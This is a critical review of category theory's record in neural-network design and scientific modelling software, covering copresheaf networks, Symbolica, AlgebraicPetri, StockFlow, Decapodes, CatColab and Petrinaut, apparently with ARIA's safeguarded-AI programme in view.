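*Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) models part of the inside of an attention layer. Attention begins by applying three matrices to every token to produce a query, a key and a value. O'Neill describes the three matrices as a single map with parameters, and the stacking of layers as a *free monad*, a standard construction for repeating an operation. The account leaves out softmax, layer normalisation and the comparison of queries with keys, which makes the attention weights depend on content. The remaining maps are linear, and a stack of linear maps is equivalent to a single one, so the account doesn't capture the reason for having many layers.

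Three papers from 2026 offer further descriptions of neural networks. *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* presents every dense feed-forward network as a model of a logical theory. *From categorized neural architectures to subexponential proof theory* derives a logic from an architecture, and contrasts this with using logic to design one. *A Functorial Formulation of Neighborhood Aggregating Deep Learning* describes convolutional, recurrent and attention networks in one language, but by its own account can't explain the strengths or limitations of multi-agent systems.

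Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, separates the phase in which a language model plans a workflow from the phase in which agents carry it out. Wang breaks a transformer into 20 kinds of action, such as word embedding and layer normalisation, and represents it as a collection of these actions with an order of execution. The paper consists of definitions and algebra, with no experiments. The 20 kinds of action describe operations but not learned weights, so they don't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one with the same architecture.

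### Networks that beat a baseline

The 2024 position paper has no experiments either, and its main examples were in use long before the theory. A test of the design claim needs a network that came out of the theory first. The table shows the best candidates with published numbers:

| Network | Task | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatEquiv | Recognising activities from phone sensors (macro-F1, higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.73 |
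| Copresheaf transformer | Heat equation (mean squared error) | 0.000264 | 0.000090 |
| Copresheaf transformer | Advection (mean squared error) | 0.000352 | 0.000120 |
| Copresheaf transformer | Unsteady Stokes flow (mean squared error) | 0.0175 | 0.0148 |
| Copresheaf graph network | Classifying molecules (accuracy) | 67.4% | 72.1% |

*Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025) presents CatEquiv, which uses a phone's motion sensors to infer whether someone is walking, sitting or lying down. The category behind it combines shifts in time, changes in sensor gain, and a hierarchy in which axes make up sensors and sensors make up the whole signal. Maruyama tested it on shifted, rescaled and randomly rotated data. The baseline in the table is a small convolutional network that handles time shifts. A convolutional network that doesn't handle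 them scored 0.12.

The improvement is large, but little of it clearly comes from category theory. Maruyama removed one feature at a time, and performance dropped most, by 0.22 and 0.18, when he removed the two features that handle rotations. Rotations form an ordinary group and aren't part of the category that Maruyama starts from. The hierarchy is the part that goes beyond groups, but no experiment removes it alone. Ignoring rotations also prevents the network from using the direction of gravity, and in one run it scored only 0.36 on sitting.

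*Copresheaf Topological Neural Networks*, by Hajij, Bastian and colleagues, makes a stronger case. Most graph networks keep every node's features in one shared space. A *copresheaf* gives each node its own space, so in a plant model a pump could have two features and a tank five. Each directed edge has a learned matrix that translates features from the first node's space to the second's. Hajij and colleagues report that such networks consistently beat conventional baselines. The figures in the table come from Paper Notes' summary of the paper.

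The errors on the heat and advection equations fell substantially, by about two thirds. The result on molecules is weaker, because the dataset (MUTAG) has only 188 molecules and the gap is about nine of them. Copresheaves also may not deserve all the credit, since *Sheaf neural networks*, a related design from 2020, already had maps that differ from edge to edge. A copresheaf on a graph puts no equations on its matrices, so it widens the choice of networks rather than narrowing it as symmetry does. Extra matrices can also add parameters, which is another possible reason for such improvements.

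*On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks* (2026) criticises the copresheaf framework as "effectively a categorical language for the description" of one pattern of combining tensors, and offers a more general framework. But *Topological Neural Operators* (2026) offers copresheaf maps as an optional extension of its own layers.

*Cooperative Sheaf Neural Networks* is perhaps the clearest example of design, because the mathematics helped to identify a limitation and remove it. The paper argues that nodes in earlier sheaf networks can't choose separately whether to send and receive information, and fixes this by defining sheaves on directed graphs. It then proves that a node can attend to a distant node while ignoring everything in between. But the networks in all these examples are small and were tested on small benchmarks, so we can learn little from them about how to design a frontier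 model.

### Symbolica

The largest commercial investment in categorical design is in Symbolica, a start-up founded in 2022 that employed Gavranović and Lessard. Baez (2024) reported in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* that the investor Vinod Khosla was putting in $30 million more, and added that some category theorists were worried about hype. An anonymous commenter mocked the founder's complaint that current methods couldn't "scale to infinity and solve all problems".

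Gavranović and Lessard replied under the post that Symbolica's original plan, which used hypergraph rewriting, had proved unviable, and that the company had turned to categorical deep learning about five months earlier. Gavranović also defended the complaint about scaling, writing that transformers can learn group symmetries from data but fail on tasks with structured recursion, such as processing lists and trees.

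This reply also weakens the case for building in symmetries, because there is less to gain if transformers learn them anyway, at least when data are plentiful. The point about recursion is the better argument for new architectures, but it has weakened since 2024, because general-purpose models have become good at writing programs and can run one when a task needs recursion. In June 2025, another commenter asked what concrete problems categories were solving in machine learning. Baez answered that category theory is "better at solving abstract problems".

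Symbolica's *Neural + Symbolic* describes the company's goal as a system, built on a "non-LLM categorical architecture", that writes provably correct programs. It also says that the company hasn't solved this problem and that "success is not guaranteed". The product Symbolica has launched is Agentica, a tool for building agents that solve problems by running code. Symbolica's *Intelligence, Redefined* says that Agentica works "on top of any model". A good benchmark score for Agentica would therefore be evidence for the agent software and the underlying model, but not for the categorical architecture. On the same page, Symbolica promises "provable invariants of model behavior under all conditions" but doesn't state what the invariants are.

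### Consequences for verification

Using category theory only to describe networks does little to make them easier to verify. Rewriting a transformer in algebraic terms leaves its weights and nonlinear operations unchanged, so verifying it with a tool such as α,β-CROWN is as hard as before.

Building symmetry into a network does help with verification. Suppose a network for the three tanks commutes with shifts, and someone proves that its prediction for tank 1 stays below 65 degrees whenever all three temperatures are between 20 and 60. The same bound then holds for tanks 2 and 3 (apart from rounding errors), because renumbering the tanks turns one case into another. Retraining preserves the symmetry, which holds for every choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$, but the 65-degree bound would need a new proof. Even with the symmetry, the network could be wrong about all three tanks in the same way.

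A safety case would need guarantees of this kind for more useful properties, such as "if the pump has stopped, the heater is off". *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) describes a method meant to build logical rules like this into a network. The networks obey the rules perfectly only in the limit as one setting grows without bound, and only for inputs that are exactly true or false. Training needs a finite setting, and the paper leaves practical implementation to future work. A verifier would need a bound on how badly the network can break the rule at the finite setting used in practice.

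For now, a modelling language would lose little by recording only a network's interface, its proved bounds and any symmetries that hold by construction.

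## The track record of category-theory software in science

Category theorists have been writing software for scientific models for several years. This work is closer to ARIA's purpose than designing neural networks is. Much of the software belongs to AlgebraicJulia, a family of packages for the programming language Julia. Its core package is Catlab, a general library for building and joining diagrams. The Topos Institute in Berkeley develops Catlab with university groups, and other packages apply it to subjects such as epidemics and fluid flow.

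### Joining an infection model to a vaccination model

AlgebraicPetri represents an epidemic as a Petri net, with a place for each population and a transition for each kind of event. Infection takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Recovery turns an infected person into a recovered one. Catlab stores the net as a database with four tables, which list the populations, the events, their inputs and their outputs.

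Under the *law of mass action*, an event happens at a rate proportional to the product of its input populations. If $S$, $I$ and $R$ are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, the infection model becomes

$$\dot S = -\beta SI, \qquad \dot I = \beta SI - \gamma I, \qquad \dot R = \gamma I.$$

A separate vaccination model has a single event, which moves people from $S$ to a vaccinated population $V$:

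$$\dot S = -\nu S, \qquad \dot V = \nu S.$$

To join the models, the user declares that the two susceptible populations are the same. The software merges their two rows in the database into one, so the events of both models now refer to it. The merged net gives

$$\dot S = -\beta SI - \nu S, \qquad \dot I = \beta SI - \gamma I, \qquad \dot R = \gamma I, \qquad \dot V = \nu S.$$

Only the equation for the shared population has changed, and its right-hand side is the sum of the two earlier ones. If 900 people are susceptible and 100 are infected, with $\beta = 0.0003$ and $\nu = 0.01$ per day, infection removes 27 susceptible people a day and vaccination removes 9, so the joint model removes 36.

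A user who forgot to declare the shared population would get two separate groups of susceptible people, one that can catch the disease and one that can be vaccinated. Vaccination would then have no effect on the epidemic. This is the two-pump mistake again, and the software can't detect it, because a model with two separate groups is also valid.

Libkind, Baas and colleagues (2022), in *An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, explain that the category theory guarantees two things. Merging the nets and then deriving the equations gives the same result as deriving the equations first and adding them, and several models can be joined in any order without changing the result. Their own example is more realistic because vaccinated people can still catch the disease. It needs a third model for contacts between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and the combined model has five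 populations. The software does the bookkeeping, but someone still has to make the scientifically difficult decision about how the groups infect each other.

The guarantee also covers only the equations, not how their solutions behave. *Double Categories of Open Systems* lists proving theorems about the behaviour of such open nets as a challenge for future work. So nobody can yet prove results about each part of an epidemic model and then use a general theorem to conclude that the epidemic dies out.

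### Splitting populations into groups

AlgebraicPetri can also *stratify* a model, which means splitting every population by age, region or another characteristic. The user supplies the disease model, a second net that describes the groups, and a *type* for every event in both. The software then computes the *pullback* of the two nets, which pairs each population with each group, and each event in the disease model with every event of the same type in the second net.

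For example, combining susceptible, infected and recovered people with two quarantine states gives six populations. If the quarantine net allows contact only between people who aren't isolating, only those people can infect each other in the combined model. Libkind and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of how travel spreads disease, in which researchers adjusted each disease model for each travel pattern by hand.

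Type checking also catches some modeling errors. In a malaria model with separate types for humans and mosquitoes, the software rejects an event that turns a susceptible human into a susceptible mosquito. If every event type has as many outputs as inputs, the total population can't change. But type checking doesn't catch a wrong infection rate.

### StockFlow and Canada's COVID-19 models

Epidemiologists more often use *stock and flow diagrams*, in which boxes are populations and thick arrows are flows between them. Thin arrows, called links, show which populations affect each flow. The StockFlow package lets users join these diagrams in the same way. A flow's rate can be any continuous function of the populations linked to it, so rates aren't limited to mass action.

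In *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, Baez, Li and colleagues (2022) use category-theory software to join a model of infection and hospital care with one of vaccination and one of people without symptoms. The combined model has nine populations. It is a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan used for daily reporting during the pandemic and that Canada's public health agency used for weekly reports on all ten provinces.

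The governments used the original model, not the StockFlow version, so this is not an example of StockFlow in real-world use. The team's COVID-19 forecasting work, cited in *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025), a later account of the mathematics behind StockFlow, used sequential Monte Carlo to update transmission models as new data arrived. The StockFlow version leaves out this part of the original and is a set of ordinary differential equations with no randomness and no conditioning.

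AlgebraicPetri's early showcase also reconstructed an existing model, in this case part of one that informed UK policy on COVID-19. Libkind and colleagues did fit their vaccination model to five months of infection data from the US state of Georgia. The fitted starting population was wrong by about a factor of ten, which they present as a reason to revise the model. The exercise showed that the tool connects to standard fitting software but produced no finding about COVID-19.

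Nathaniel Osgood, a computer scientist at the University of Saskatchewan who worked on Canada's pandemic response, is the strongest link between these tools and public health. Baez writes in *Applied Category Theory for Modeling* that Osgood's team uses StockFlow extensively, but Osgood co-wrote the StockFlow paper, so this is use by the package's own developers. Wolchover (2026) reports in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that StockFlow has yet to spread among epidemiologists and that Osgood teaches it to students in the hope that the next generation will adopt it.

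### Decapodes and the cost of generality

Decapodes handles *partial differential equations*, which describe quantities that vary over space as well as time, such as the temperature of flowing air. The user draws each physical law as a diagram of variables and operators, then joins the diagrams at shared variables. The software does the rest in three steps:

1. It replaces each operator with a version that works on a mesh of triangles.
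2. It sorts the operations so that the program calculates every quantity before using it.
3. It writes a Julia program and passes it to a standard solver.

The second step needs an explicit formula for every intermediate quantity. If $\phi$ is the flow of heat, $k$ the conductivity and $C$ the temperature, Decapodes accepts $\phi = k\nabla C$ but not $k^{-1}\phi = \nabla C$, although the two are equivalent whenever $k$ isn't zero. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that the simulation is numerically stable.

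Morris, Baas and colleagues (2024), in *Decapodes*, compared it with SU2, an established open-source simulator. The temperature and velocity columns show the average relative difference between the two programs' results:

| Problem | Decapodes, seconds per simulated second | SU2, seconds per simulated second | Difference in temperature | Difference in velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air flowing past heated cylinders | 50,400 | 94.3 | 1.4% | 34% |
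| Air circulating in a heated box | 28,600 | 9.08 | 3.7% | 24% |

Decapodes was about 530 times slower on the first problem and 3,150 times slower on the second. The categorical part probably isn't the cause. On the second problem, each time step took 0.07 seconds in Decapodes and 0.09 in SU2, but Decapodes needed about 400,000 steps per simulated second, while SU2 needed 100. SU2 uses an *implicit* method, which solves an equation at each step and so stays stable with much longer steps. Morris and colleagues expect that adding such methods to Decapodes would be straightforward but take significant engineering effort.

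Morris and colleagues call the errors low, which is fair for temperature but seems generous for velocity, even allowing for the large relative errors that can occur where the air is almost still. They suspect that different starting conditions explain much of the discrepancy on the first problem. Their software is slower, but it lets users write new combinations of physical laws themselves, whereas SU2's developers had already programmed in this kind of heat transfer. Morris and colleagues say this has drastically reduced the time needed to get a first simulation of a new model, but the benchmarks don't measure that time.

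The US defence research agency DARPA funded Decapodes through four awards. One came from ASKEM, a programme to automate extracting scientific knowledge and building models from it. DARPA's support shows that a funder outside category theory found the idea promising, but it isn't evidence that anyone relies on the results.

### DisCoPy and CatColab

DisCoPy, the Python toolkit for string diagrams, is a separate project that Giovanni de Felice, Alexis Toumi and Bob Coecke introduced in 2020. Users assign an array of numbers to each box in a diagram, and the software multiplies the arrays according to the diagram.

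DisCoPy's main application has been quantum computing. The company Quantinuum used it to build lambeq, a toolkit for processing language on quantum computers. De Felice and Toumi also helped write lambeq, which later switched to its own code for diagrams. This was serious use, but again mostly by people close to the library.

CatColab is the Topos Institute's attempt to reach people who don't program. It runs in a web browser, and several people can edit a model together. Patterson's *CatColab* (2024) announced it in October, and Carlson's *CatColab 0.2* (2025) still called it experimental the following February. It has developed quickly since then. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) added Petri nets and let users import one model into another. In one example, a general predator–prey model appears twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, with the rabbits shared.

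By June, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users could join models in any of CatColab's modelling languages by sharing variables. They could also write and simulate their own systems of polynomial differential equations. CatColab's link to the Julia packages was only a proof of concept, so it did not yet support partial differential equations or simulations of individual agents. In January, the developers wrote that the tool had only just reached the stage where they could talk seriously with experts in other fields about what those experts need.

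### Little of this software handles probability

Most of these tools produce deterministic equations, which can mislead when numbers are small. Suppose one infected person joins 900 susceptible people, with the same $\beta$ as before and a recovery rate $\gamma$ of 0.1 per day. This person infects 0.27 others a day on average, which exceeds the recovery rate, so the differential equations always predict an epidemic. But the person may recover before infecting anyone, and so may the next few cases. If infections and recoveries happen at random, the outbreak dies out early with probability about 0.1/0.27, or 37%.

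The Petri net is the same in both cases, and only its interpretation differs. Separating a model from the ways of running it is one of the main advantages that Baez claims for the categorical approach, and here the advantage is real. But the developers have mostly implemented the deterministic interpretation:

| Tool | Example | Treatment of probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlgebraicPetri | Vaccination model with five populations | Mostly differential equations; the same nets can also run at random |
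| StockFlow | COVID-19 model with nine populations | Differential equations |
| Decapodes | Air flow in two dimensions | Differential equations |
| DisCoPy | Language processing on quantum computers | Exact, if each box is a finite kernel written as an array |
| CatColab | A bacterium's pathway for breaking down sugar | Random simulation of Petri nets since January 2026 |

CatColab's simulation of Petri nets was its first analysis to include randomness. The simulation draws samples, so it can estimate the 37% but can't prove a bound on it. CatColab can also check which states a net can reach, but not how likely the net is to reach them. Of these tools, DisCoPy comes closest to the kernels and string diagrams of categorical probability.

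### Adoption compared with Stan and Modelica

Stan has thousands of citations, far more than any of the first Julia packages, though it is only a few years older. The software built on each is more informative than citation counts. The R packages brms and rstanarm use Stan to fit regressions, and Meta built its forecasting tool Prophet on it. The packages that build on Catlab, such as AlgebraicPetri, StockFlow and Decapodes, come mostly from one circle of collaborators.

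The difference also shows in epidemiology, the field where the categorical tools are strongest. Seth Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate how much lockdowns had slowed COVID-19 in 11 European countries, and published the result in *Nature* in June 2020. No comparable result has come from AlgebraicPetri or StockFlow.

Modelica is a more direct competitor for modelling plants. Engineers have used this language since the late 1990s to build models of cars, buildings and power stations from reusable parts, and several companies sell software for it. Its components join at connectors, where quantities such as voltage must match and flows such as electric current must add up to zero. Modelica can therefore join two power grids at a shared line, which kernels can't easily do. But it is mostly deterministic, so it doesn't solve the probabilistic part of ARIA's problem.

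### Tools from ARIA's programme

ARIA has funded software as well as theory. HASH, a software company, leads the programme's work on how people interact with its tools. In April 2026, the programme's code repository listed three published tools. Two are small utilities that help programmers work with AI coding assistants, and the third is Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets.

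Petrinaut handles randomness best among these tools. It supports *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets*, whose tokens carry data that can change continuously, with or without noise, and whose events happen after random delays. A post in the ARIA SgAI Notebook, where the programme's teams publish working documents, says the programme is investing in this format. The format came from aviation safety research, not category theory. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed it at the Dutch aerospace laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions.

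The ARIA SgAI Notebook demonstrates the approach on a company that delivers liquid gas to customers' tanks. Even the simplest version of the model, which has no probabilities, can reveal a bad policy. If the company sends a refill only after the customer has used 8 units, and ignores the gas that boils off, the tank can run dry before the count reaches 8. The customer then has no gas left to use, so the count stays below 8 and no refill ever comes.

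Adding time and a second customer reveals another risk. The first customer's tank loses about 0.96 units an hour and triggers an order at 16 units, enough for about 17 hours. If the only tanker has just left for the other customer, it needs on average 9 hours to get there, 4 to return and 6 to reach the first customer, a total of 19 hours, so the first customer runs out about two hours before the tanker arrives. This version uses an exponential distribution for travel times, so about 8% of the journeys that average six hours would take less than half an hour. The full version uses a more realistic distribution.

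These models are useful, but Petrinaut only simulates them. In May 2026 HASH said it was excited to add probabilistic proofs of safety. It reported pilot projects with companies in chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains but gave no results. The repository listed joining Petri nets as an exploratory design in progress and simplifying them as planned work. CatColab can already join ordinary Petri nets, and its version 0.6 has an experimental feature for importing nets from Petrinaut, so the two tools may eventually complement each other.

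The research lab Ink & Switch maintains Automerge, which merges changes when several people edit the same document. CatColab now uses Automerge to store its documents. Ink & Switch's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI* says that, given the goals and timelines of ARIA's programme as a whole, "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome." The lab expects its own open-source components to be valuable anyway, which seems right, since shared editing is useful whether or not the models contain any category theory.

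### Would ordinary modular code do as well?

A sceptic could point out that several years of work have produced small demonstrations, few outside users and gains that good programmers already get with ordinary code. A programmer can combine infection and vaccination by writing a function for each that returns its rates of change, then adding the results. Two nested loops can split populations into groups. FEniCS and Firedrake already generate solvers from equations without category theory, although Morris and colleagues say that users still have to edit equations by hand to reuse them in these tools.

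Switching also means rebuilding existing models. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads one of ARIA's theory projects, told Wolchover that modellers ask how long that would take, and that it is "a big investment before you can reap the benefits." Climate scientists haven't adopted the approach, partly because their current models work well enough.

Baez presents category theory as a complement to other modelling techniques, not a replacement. Its advantage should be greatest when models keep changing and several teams have to understand each other's assumptions. A diagram records which variables the parts of a model share, so software can redraw the model, stratify it or translate it into another format. If the same model were coded as two functions and a sum, the programmer would have to remember which variables the functions share.

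ARIA SgAI Notebook's *Changing the frame* gives the best example of this, using US air travel data. The data come in three tables, which list tickets, the one-way trips that make up each ticket, and the flights that make up each trip. A user can state that a flight's ticket must match its trip's ticket, and the software checks this rule for every row. If the rule holds, the ticket column in the flight table is redundant and the user can delete it. The user can then move the details of each airport, which all three tables repeat, into a separate table. A formal map between the old and new layouts determines how to convert the data.

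Ordinary databases can check links between tables, but changing the layout usually requires custom code that is easy to get wrong. Deriving the conversion from a map is therefore an improvement, and the idea comes from category theory. However, someone still has to specify the map, and the example involves no physics or probability.

*Changing the frame* also argues that AI makes strict formats more attractive. AI agents write code easily but tend to lose track of a project's unwritten assumptions, so it helps to have a reliable checker enforce them. In the air-travel example, language models were good at suggesting further rules, and the checker rejected those that the data violated. Agents can also learn an unfamiliar tool quickly, which weakens the objection that such tools take too much effort to learn.

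But agents also make ordinary modular code and its tests easier to write, so the case for the categorical tools depends on how many errors their checks catch that ordinary tests would miss. Those checks still have gaps. The 2022 version of StockFlow couldn't enforce the rule that a flow depends only on the populations linked to it. An agent could write a flow that depends on a population with no link in the diagram, and a person who reviewed only the diagram wouldn't see that dependence.
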